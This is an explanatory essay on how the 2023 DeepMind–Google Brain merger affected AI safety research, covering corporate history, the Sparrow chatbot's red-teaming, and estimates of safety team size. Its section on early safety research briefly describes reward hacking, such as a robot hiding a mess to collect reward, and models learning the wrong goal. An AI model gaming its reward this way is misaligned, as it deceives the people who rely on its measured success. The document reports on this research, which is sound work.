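# The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain as a test of safety research under product pressure

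## The merger of April 2023 and what it could show about safety research

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Google formed it on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, with Google Brain, a deep learning team within Google's research division in Mountain View, California. The merged unit's first large task was to build Gemini, a family of general AI models that Google now offers as a chatbot and has put into its search engine and phones. Press reports often still call the whole unit DeepMind, though strictly that name refers to the London laboratory before the merger.

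DeepMind also employed researchers who studied how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. From April 2023, they worked in the same unit and under the same chief executive as the people building Google's response to its competitors. Many AI companies now do their safety research in-house, so this group's experience could help show whether such research suffers or benefits when the company is under pressure to ship a product.

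### Two laboratories with different habits

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind's best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither was a Google product. Alba and Love (2023) reported on the day of the merger, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that people inside Alphabet typically saw the laboratory as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in Google's services.

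Google Brain, which started in 2011, stayed closer to Google's business. Google used its work in speech recognition, photo search and translation. In 2017 researchers there published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly every current chatbot. By 2022 both groups were building large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it.

DeepMind and Google Brain were rivals, and both wanted to stay separate. According to The Decoder's *Gemini*, a spring 2023 article that relays reporting by the news site The Information, DeepMind operated almost independently of Google, and its founders had tried for years to gain more independence. Ynetnews' *AI wars*, which draws on the same reporting, describes years of hostility between Google and DeepMind, with disagreements mostly about ethical oversight. The two were therefore at odds over who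 should supervise powerful AI well before anyone proposed a merger.

### The alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public since 2021. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) gives two reasons. LaMDA's answers could be wrong, biased or disturbing, and Google feared that releasing it would be irresponsible and hurt the company's reputation. A chatbot was also a poor fit for advertising, because a single written answer leaves less room for sponsored links than a page of search results. Search had brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. Pichai, Google's chief executive, still gave the safety reason in 2025. He told an interviewer that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few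 months later, but that "it still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

Caution cost Google very little until ChatGPT appeared, because it also protected the company's advertising, but afterwards it looked expensive. Alphabet's shares fell 12 per cent in the five weeks to New Year's Day. In December Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that management had declared a "code red". Drawing on a memo and an audio recording, they described how Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups, and how Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of Google's services) and elsewhere to help develop and release AI products. "I did not issue a code red," Pichai later said in an interview quoted by Search Engine Journal, though he confirmed that he had asked teams to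 move urgently. The reassignments, which his denial does not contradict, are an early case of staff with a safety function moving to product work, four months before the merger. Grant and Metz do not describe what those people then did, and some may have spent their time testing the new products for harm.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A screenshot in the announcement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost $100 billion of market value within 48 hours of journalists pointing it out. Kahn also reports that contract workers who rated Bard's answers complained about their working conditions. One said that raters had as little as five minutes to assess detailed answers on complex topics, and the contractors feared that the haste would make Bard unsafe. Google replied that their ratings were one data point among many. Alba and Love add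 that by April, Google workers were saying the company had compromised on misinformation and other harms to catch up. These accounts come from aggrieved or unnamed people and concern Bard, which was not DeepMind's product, but they do show the kind of pressure that DeepMind's researchers were about to face.

Computing power was part of the reason for the merger. Google Brain and DeepMind each wanted to build a rival to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and each project would have needed an enormous number of chips. According to The Decoder, a person familiar with the situation told The Information that the two groups had "little choice but to work together". They had begun the joint project, already called Gemini, some weeks before Google announced the merger. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Brain, later explained that the name (Latin for "twins") referred to the two language-model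 teams, as The Decoder reported when the model came out.

### What Google announced on 20 April 2023

Google published two notes to staff that day, one by Pichai and one by Hassabis. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai; two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that he would no longer manage large teams. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that Dean's first assignment would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", meaning models that handle images, sound and other material as well as text. The models became Gemini. According to Liedtke and O'Brien (2023), Google unveiled it less than eight months later and immediately began building versions of it into Bard and the Pixel 8 Pro phone.

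Both notes mention safety. Pichai wrote that the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". He did not explain why one unit would be safer than two, and he named no safety team and promised no staff, money or review procedure for safety. He wrote that work on "responsible AI" would remain in Google Research, under James Manyika, the executive in charge of technology and society. Part of Google's work on the social effects of AI therefore stayed outside the unit that would build its most powerful models.

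Hassabis wrote more about speed. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023) uses the words "safely and responsibly" in an argument for going faster. It argues that building general AI safely means solving very hard scientific problems, and that to do this the unit needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. Hassabis introduced Eli Collins, a vice-president of product, as a member of his leadership team, and announced a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research. There was no corresponding post or board for safety or ethics.

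That is weak evidence, because a note written to reassure several thousand employees on the day of a reorganisation is a poor guide to budgets, and Hassabis said that clarity about individual teams would follow. But outsiders noticed the gap. On an internet forum devoted to AI risk, a reader asked whether the merger would weaken DeepMind's safety team, isolate it, or move its people from research on catastrophe to making chatbots say agreeable things. Colbourn (2023), in *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismissed the repeated "responsible" as "corporate safetywashing". Another participant in the thread thought the emphasis on "faster" and "accelerate" left real doubt about how much Hassabis cared about safety, but conceded that public-relations prose reveals little and that a person who expected such a laboratory to exist anyway might well prefer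 to run it. A third suggested that Google's leaders might believe that dangerous AI was a long way off, or that making it safe would be fairly easy.

### Which research counts as safety

The forum reader was assuming a distinction between kinds of research that is important for understanding what happened after 2023. Technical AGI safety is research on preventing severe harm from AI systems that are at least as capable as people. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A researcher might study, for example, whether a model could learn to deceive the people who check its work. Present-day safety deals with the harms of current models, such as dangerous medical advice, abuse and bias, and a company that sells a chatbot needs it whatever its views on AGI. Ethics and responsibility research covers the social effects, fairness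 and misuse of AI. Historically, separate teams have done this work, often with different training and concerns from those of AGI researchers.

Google DeepMind's main group for technical AGI safety is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which grew out of two DeepMind teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. The AI Responsibility team is separate and had about 90 people by the time Google moved it out of the unit in 2026. Google also has a written procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework, for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. These safeguards are meant to be stronger when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a defined level of dangerous ability. Google publishes model cards as well, which are short documents on a model's training, uses, limits and safety tests.

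### Two predictions

The forum question reflects a fear that product work will crowd out safety research by taking its staff, computing power, attention or freedom to publish. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who know how to find faults in a language model are also the people a product team wants in the weeks before a launch. Chips used for a safety experiment could instead be training the next model. Managers have a reason to hold back a paper that exposes a weakness in a commercial system, because it may embarrass the company or help a competitor. A safety researcher also has a harder time arguing for delay when their superior is responsible for the launch date. Fortune (2026) later described the merger as part of a return to a "shipping culture" at Google, and reported that co-founder Sergey Brin had recommended 60-hour weeks to employees by February 2025.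 Long-term research is the easiest work to postpone in a unit run that way.

The opposite prediction is that working close to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) helps safety research. Google's announcement includes this claim but only hints at the argument for it, by mentioning Google's computing resources. Much alignment research needs large models to experiment on, and the freedom to change how a model learns or to inspect its internal workings. A small laboratory may not be able to afford this, and outsiders usually cannot get such access. Google's commercial success would also pay for more researchers. Finally, safety staff who work beside the Gemini developers can alter the training of a model that hundreds of millions of people will use, whereas a separate institute can only publish advice that developers may ignore.

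The two views lead to different expectations:

| | If product work crowds out safety research | If closeness to Gemini helps safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Fewer safety staff, or a falling share of the unit; researchers drawn into product tasks | More posts and more computing power |
| Publications | Fewer papers, or later ones, especially on the faults of Google's own models | A steady or growing output, with experiments that need access to frontier models |
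| Organisation | Weaker independence; managers with product duties decide what safety staff may study or say | Safety staff take part in training and release decisions, and their methods become company rules |

Headcount and papers are easier to interpret than organisational changes, but they can also mislead. A safety team might double in size because Google needs more people to test Gemini before each release. That would confirm the prediction of growth even if the team did less long-term research. Organisational changes are harder to interpret because the same change can support either side. A safety group that moves closer to the Gemini developers may have gained influence or lost independence, and readers can't tell which from an organisation chart. Better evidence would be a case in which safety staff changed or delayed a release against commercial interest. Companies seldom publish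 such cases, so the absence of a public one does not prove that none occurred.

### The limits of a before-and-after comparison

The merger is a single case without a control group, so nobody can observe what DeepMind's safety researchers would have done if it had stayed separate after April 2023. ChatGPT would have affected them anyway, and a separate DeepMind would still have wanted a rival to GPT-4. Alphabet had also already tightened its control over DeepMind. In February 2023 it announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for ventures with a less immediate payoff, and would include it in corporate costs. Competition also caused the merger, so a change that seems to result from the merger may result from competition instead. Other AI companies offer some comparison, but each has its own history and owners.

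The starting date is also unclear. Google was reassigning staff in December 2022, and joint work on Gemini began before the merger was announced, so the months just before April 2023 are not a clean baseline. Publication also takes time, so a paper that appears in late 2023 may report experiments from 2022.

Safety research has grown across the whole field, so a rising headcount at Google DeepMind could reflect only that trend. Headcount has to be compared with the size of the organization, too. If a safety team grows from 20 people to 30 while the unit around it doubles, the team is 50% larger but its share of the staff has fallen by a quarter. Google could truthfully report growth while a critic truthfully reported decline. The result also depends on which teams are counted. A count of technical AGI safety alone may show expansion, while one that includes the ethics and responsibility groups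 may show a loss.

Finally, much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. Google has reason to publicise growth and influence. Employees who talk to journalists are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, and they usually speak anonymously. When Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep its research autonomy.

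## Safety and ethics research at DeepMind and Google Brain before the merger

The independence that engineers saw DeepMind losing in 2026 had never been secure. Its founders bargained over ethical control before they sold the company, and they later spent years trying to leave Google. Still, DeepMind's researchers had considerable freedom day to day, and some used it to work on safety long before Google needed a chatbot.

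### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Facebook had offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines, he told TIME in the January 2023 profile *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. Military use was one of those red lines. According to TIME's 2025 interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis obtained a pledge, no longer in force, that nobody would ever use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

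9to5Google, relaying a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which DeepMind and Google signed in the year before the sale. The contract reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build, "whenever it may be created", and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Only one person familiar with the transaction is cited as the source for the contract's existence, and neither company has published the text.

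Even if that account is accurate, the contract had little effect on ordinary research. Under this clause, the board would gain control only once AGI existed and was recognized as such. Google could put a language model that fell short of AGI into a product without triggering the clause. None of the reported terms promised safety researchers jobs, computing power or the right to publish.

Outsiders could not check whether the ethics board did anything. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said at a press conference about AlphaGo, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well". He added that the board was internal and dealt with confidential matters. There is no public record of the board changing a decision, though it may have been a serious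 body.

### The attempt to leave Google

Hassabis and Suleyman evidently wanted more than this. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, writes that the two men recruited Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which summarises Mallaby's account. DeepMind's administrative expenses were about £717 million in 2019, according to its accounts, so the pledge would have lasted little more than a year at that rate. An independent DeepMind would also have had to find another supplier of chips, or pay Google for them.

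DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more autonomy collapsed in April 2021, and Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. The Wall Street Journal reported the story the following month, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the central passages. The founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. The Journal's podcast on the story, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, says that Google ended the negotiations.

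Hassabis also told staff on that 2021 call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one from 2014 or operated alongside it. The idea in 2014 had been to put some decisions out of Google's reach. DeepMind already lacked formal independence two years before the merger, so the merger did not cause it.

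Although Google had formal control of DeepMind, it did not control the lab's daily work. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reports that until 2023 DeepMind could use Google's money and hardware while its staff were free to pursue open-ended research, including on safety. Mallaby likewise writes that Google's cash spared DeepMind's scientists from worrying much about revenue. The founders had failed to break away from Google, but Google was paying for research that few independent companies could have afforded. This arrangement suited safety researchers well, but it depended on Google's willingness to continue it.

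### Turning safety into experiments

Google Brain had an early part in this research. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a machine learning system might cause an accident. The group came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain each problem:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room (a harmful side effect).
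- It covers a mess so that it no longer sees one, and collects its reward for a clean floor (reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success).
- It has to learn which stray objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone, though its owner has no time to answer a question about each (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
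- It takes habits that were harmless in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, a difference between the training conditions and the real ones).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described problems that machine learning researchers could start working on immediately, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk had dealt with hypothetical superintelligence. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who helped write the paper while at Google Brain, left for OpenAI in 2016 and 2018 respectively. Both later helped found Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors. Other people at Google Brain continued to study how models fail and how they work internally, but Brain had no publicly known technical AGI safety group on the scale of DeepMind's.

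DeepMind's researchers turned several of the same problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small computer games in which an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, moves around a grid. Besides the reward, the researchers keep a score, hidden from the agent, that takes into account the safe behaviour they want.

In the game about side effects, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step, so shorter routes score higher. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good because the agent cannot pull it. A slightly longer route moves the box sideways to a square from which the agent could put it back. Only the hidden score includes a penalty for cornering the box. Leike and colleagues trained two standard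 learning algorithms on the game, and both took the short route.

That result is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the box. Designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward, and the game gives researchers a simple way to check whether a new training method copes with such omissions. Failing the test is a bad sign for a robot in a real house, which is a harder setting, though passing proves little. The experiments needed no large model, and DeepMind released the code, so a student could repeat them. Safety researchers gained almost nothing at this stage from working alongside a product team.

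### Learning the reward from people

Nobody can list every vase in advance. One alternative is to let people judge an agent's behaviour and to train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), a joint group from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to do this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The reward model gives each clip a total score, r, and turns the two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

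P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the formula yields a 73 per cent chance that the person will prefer A. If the person picks B, training adjusts the reward model to raise B's score relative to A's. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn the highest score it can, and new clips of its behaviour go back to the person. The group could recognise a good backflip but had no formula for one. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

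The method breaks down when people can't recognise good work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed an answer in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which became a kind of programme for DeepMind's alignment research. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person who had to read a whole novel before giving each piece of feedback would never give enough. So developers first use human feedback to train assistants on easier tasks, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar. The person then uses the assistants' reports to judge the novel. Developers could repeat this step, with each generation of assistants helping people to evaluate the next.

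The proposal assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. That seems true of backflips and many novels, but less clearly true of a security plan or a scientific argument with a subtle flaw. If all the helpers miss the same flaw, the person making the final judgment will miss it too. An agent may also find behaviour that scores well with the reward model but that no person would approve of. Leike and colleagues treated these as research problems, and much of the later work on scalable oversight tries to solve them. Leike left for OpenAI in 2021, so DeepMind too was losing prominent safety researchers to competitors before the merger.

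### Sparrow

By 2022 DeepMind was applying these methods to Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence when answering questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built it from Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They also wrote 23 rules for Sparrow to follow, including not to offer medical advice and not to pretend to be human.

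The team then collected two kinds of judgement. Some participants chose the best of several answers, and their choices were used to train a reward model like the one described above. Others were given a single rule and tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it. Someone with the medical rule, for example, might describe a pain and ask which pills to take. Participants marked whether the answer broke the rule, and the team used these marks to train a separate model to detect violations. Finally, the team trained Sparrow using both models at once, rewarding it most for answers that were useful and within the rules.

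People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the chatbot, which had not been trained on the rules, broke them about three times as often. When a factual question called for evidence, Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with a source 78 per cent of the time. These are DeepMind's own measurements, and they cover only the 23 rules. The team also found that training on rules did not remove social biases and could make some of them worse.

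Sparrow suggests that DeepMind's safety research was not wholly remote from products. OpenAI used the same basic method, training with human preferences and a reward model, to make ChatGPT, which it released two months after DeepMind described Sparrow. The method both stops a chatbot from insulting people and makes it pleasant enough to sell. DeepMind had still not released Sparrow in March 2023, when Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* reported that Hassabis expected to make it more widely available that year. He had attributed the delay partly to work on features such as citing sources, and had told TIME that caution was right. At the time of the Axios report, Google had announced Bard but had opened it only to selected testers.

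### The two safety teams

By 2022, DeepMind had organised most of its technical AGI safety work into two teams. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, which worked largely on language models and on ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Sparrow was part of this work. Rohin Shah led the Alignment team, which studied a broader range of problems, including how a well-trained system could still end up with the wrong goal.

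The fullest public account of this work around the time of the merger is a long interview with Shah by Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*. They published it seven weeks after the merger, but the conversation may be older, since the interviewer speaks of a podcast from March as something he had listened to the day before. Shah described himself as leading "one of the two safety-focused teams at DeepMind" and as managing "a few reports". That is no headcount, though it does suggest a group in which the leader knew everybody's project. (The team's later growth is a separate question, and starting from so small a base makes large percentages easy to reach.)

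Shah listed three lines of technical work. Scalable oversight is work on improving the human feedback that developers use to train a model. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its decisions. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm if something led it to try. For these evaluations, the researchers trained models to do dangerous things in a simulation and watched how far they got, reasoning that it was better to discover what the models could do while somebody was monitoring them.

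Shah also gave an example of the Alignment team's more theoretical interests. He argued that training a model with a sensible reward function, the rule that hands out reward, would not necessarily produce a model that pursues that reward, although many machine learning researchers assumed it would. Reward affects the network only through the small corrections that the training process makes after each batch of experience, so two reward functions that lead to identical corrections on the agent's actual experience produce the same network. For example, in a game where a coin always lies at the right-hand end, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would produce the same agent. Its designers could not tell from its behaviour which of the two it had learned to seek until somebody moved the coin.

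Some of the work had no practical use in view. Shah had just finished a project on "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much further training, suddenly learns the general rule. He had hoped that understanding it would help with alignment. He thought the science was good but said the benefit to alignment "hasn't fully panned out". A laboratory under heavy pressure to release products would probably find such a project hard to justify, so whether similar work continued after 2023 is a useful sign of whether the research agenda changed.

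### Ethics research at DeepMind

The London Review of Books credits Suleyman, who pushed for projects with clear benefits to society, with setting up DeepMind's AI ethics unit. DeepMind launched the unit as DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017, with about eight staff and a group of unpaid outside advisers, and planned to expand the staff to 25 within a year. Its subjects included privacy, fairness, the economic effects of AI and responsibility for AI systems' mistakes.

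In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind had used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury and one of the few products the company had developed itself. DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers to oversee its health business, but the panel ended after the company announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would move to Google. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 after allegations of bullying.

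The best-known result of the ethics research was *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, false information, malicious use, the harms of talking to a machine that seems human, and the effects on jobs and the environment. Weidinger and colleagues also described how each harm comes about. For instance, a model might reveal a person's address because it memorised the address from its training data or correctly inferred it from other facts. Deleting the address from the data would prevent only the leak from memory.

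In December 2021, DeepMind published its taxonomy of possible harms from language models together with its description of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The ethics researchers were therefore studying the kind of system their colleagues were building, before any of it reached the public. However, the taxonomy did not give anyone the power to hold a model back.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

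A year earlier, a dispute at Google Research over similar subject matter had ended very differently. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI team, worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others on a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from the models. It also argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant groups and their prejudices, and that the data sets are too large for anyone to inspect properly. It warned that readers may see meaning and intent where there is none, because a model strings words together fluently without understanding them.

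Google's search engine depended on language models. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and what the objections were, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru has always maintained that Google fired her.

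Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, defended the decision in a message to staff. He wrote that the group had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. A journal referee might reasonably object to missing literature, but other Google researchers answered that internal review had never worked that way. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Samy Bengio, the Google Brain manager to whom Gebru had reported, resigned that spring.

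Whichever side was right about the deadline, managers could stop an ethics paper on grounds that they did not at first disclose, and the researchers had no independent body to appeal to. This was not an isolated case. Dave and Dastin (2020) reported for Reuters, in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. According to internal documents and researchers, it had asked staff on at least three occasions not to present its technology in a negative light.

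DeepMind had no part in the dispute, and its own researchers published on several of the same harms a year later. DeepMind may have given its researchers more freedom, but their paper may also have been less awkward to publish. Weidinger and colleagues catalogued risks so that developers could reduce them, while Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether anyone should be building such large models. Google Brain therefore brought a history of commercial interference with ethics papers into the merged unit, so a later case of interference would not necessarily be a product of the merger.

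### Publication and product work on the eve of the merger

DeepMind published a great deal of research, but it sometimes weighed the risks first. In 2022 its researchers found that most developers were making their language models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it performed better with about the same amount of computing. Competitors could use the finding to build stronger models without spending more. According to TIME, DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether releasing the research would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might use it to build powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind published it, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know".

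That is one of the few cases in which the public knows what the board debated, and the research was published anyway. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was already having second thoughts about openness. In January 2023, three months before the merger, he told TIME that laboratories would have to start thinking about "freeloaders", people and even countries that read published research and contribute none. He presented the case for publishing less as a matter of safety, citing misuse, but withholding research from freeloaders would also protect a company's lead.

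DeepMind had some limited contact with products. It had supplied the voice of Google's digital assistant and software that cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres. Its safety teams were further from this work than most of its other teams. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that besides research he spent much of his time on "outreach and internal engagement", trying to make alignment part of how DeepMind saw its core priorities. This suggests that the safety teams were not yet central to the company.

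Shah thought this was changing, partly because of product pressure. He said laboratories now had models capable enough for many uses but could not rely on them to behave well, so making a model do good things and not bad ones had become "the bottleneck to actually getting useful products out into the world". Interest in the work on fairness, privacy and disinformation was also rising. Colleagues who had joined to do interesting machine learning, and had rarely thought about AGI, were becoming more receptive to arguments about risk. Others were anxious and asked in the safety teams' chat channels what anybody was going to do. Shah cautioned that he saw more of the worried people than of the excited ones, and that DeepMind was too large for him to have a good overall picture.

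He could also say publicly that he would favour slowing AI progress worldwide, if somebody could enforce it, and that many colleagues agreed, including some outside the safety teams. He was less sure about a pause by one company or for a fixed period, partly because some safety research goes better with the most capable models. Stronger models are better at criticising another model's answers, and they make it easier for researchers to build a convincing example of a misaligned system to study. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, safety researchers might lose months they could have spent working with the next generation of models and gain no extra time before the dangerous ones arrived.

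By early 2023, DeepMind's safety researchers worked in small teams and had wide discretion over what to study, but they had no formal protection from Google. Some of their research could not be done in simple grid environments, and they increasingly needed the large models that Google was about to build for its products. Shah expected to have most of his influence by advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind, on how to align its most powerful systems. He thought it quite possible that a laboratory would choose a poor method simply because nobody had asked the right people.

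## The size of the AGI safety team from 2022 to 2026

DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams advertised for staff in the spring of 2022. They described their research plans at length but did not say how many people they had. They wanted research scientists and engineers, as well as cognitive scientists who could run experiments with human judges. All the jobs were in London, and the teams expected this to be their only hiring round of the year.

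An outsider tried to count them later in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* covers people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It estimated that DeepMind had 20 such technical researchers. The author collected the publications that DeepMind had tagged as safety research and counted the different names on them. This method misses people who had not published and includes colleagues from other teams who had helped with a single paper. The author gave a range of 5 to 60, so 20 is an informed guess. The paper also estimated that OpenAI had 20 researchers and Anthropic 15, out of 277 worldwide.

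### The reorganisation of February 2024

In February 2024, ten months after the merger, Google DeepMind brought much of its safety work together in a new organisation, AI Safety and Alignment. Its head was Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied how robots and people interact. By August, the organisation's three parts were ASAT, Gemini Safety, and Voices of All in Alignment.

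ASAT took over from the two DeepMind teams. Its AGI Alignment side worked on subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight, and its Frontier Safety side tested models for dangerous abilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework. Gemini Safety trained the current Gemini models to behave safely and ran automated attacks on them to find weaknesses. Voices of All in Alignment studied how a model should serve people whose values and opinions differ.

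Dragan therefore managed both the researchers who worried about future systems and the people who made the current product safe. This could make it easier to get ASAT's work into Gemini, but she could also draw on ASAT's staff if she was short of people before a launch. Rohin Shah, who had led the Alignment team and now helped to lead ASAT, said there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety. Several ASAT projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at methods that researchers could test on current models. This overlap makes ASAT's size harder to measure, because two people doing similar work could be on different teams.

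Geoffrey Irving, the head of Scalable Alignment, moved to the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, and did not lead the combined team. His departure left Shah as the only remaining member of the pair who had led DeepMind's safety teams before the merger. In August 2024, ASAT's leaders were Shah, Dragan, Dave Orr, and Allan Dafoe, who also ran a team on AI governance. Shane Legg was the executive sponsor.

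DeepMind lost a senior researcher when Irving left, but his departure is weak evidence that product work was driving safety researchers out. He joined a public body that was less than a year old and needed people with his experience. ASAT continued his main line of research, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a less capable judge can choose between them.

### The growth that the team reported in August 2024

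ASAT published its first growth figures in August 2024, reporting that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. When a reader asked how large the team was now, Shah answered that this depended a good deal on where one drew the boundary, and that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible. The range excluded people who worked on present-day safety or on making models robust against deliberate attack.

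These figures are enough to work out roughly how large the team was at the start of 2023. Growth of 39 per cent multiplies a team by 1.39, and growth of 37 per cent multiplies the result by 1.37:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The team had therefore grown by about 90 per cent in under 20 months. If it had 30 or 50 members at the end of that period, it had started with about 16 or 26 and had about 22 or 36 at the end of 2023.

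| | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about 16 | about 26 |
| End of 2023 | about 22 | about 36 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 50 |

The outside estimate of 20 for 2022 falls between the two starting figures. This agreement is encouraging because the figures come from different sources, names on papers and the team's own growth rates. However, the outside estimate has a range of 5 to 60, which would have been hard to contradict.

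The growth looks more modest in people than in percentages. The team gained about six people in 2023 and eight in the first months of 2024 on the narrow boundary, or about ten and fourteen on the wide boundary. These are net figures, so the team must have hired more people than this if anyone left. With numbers this small, a few people starting in January rather than December can change the annual rate a lot, so the apparent acceleration in 2024 may mean little.

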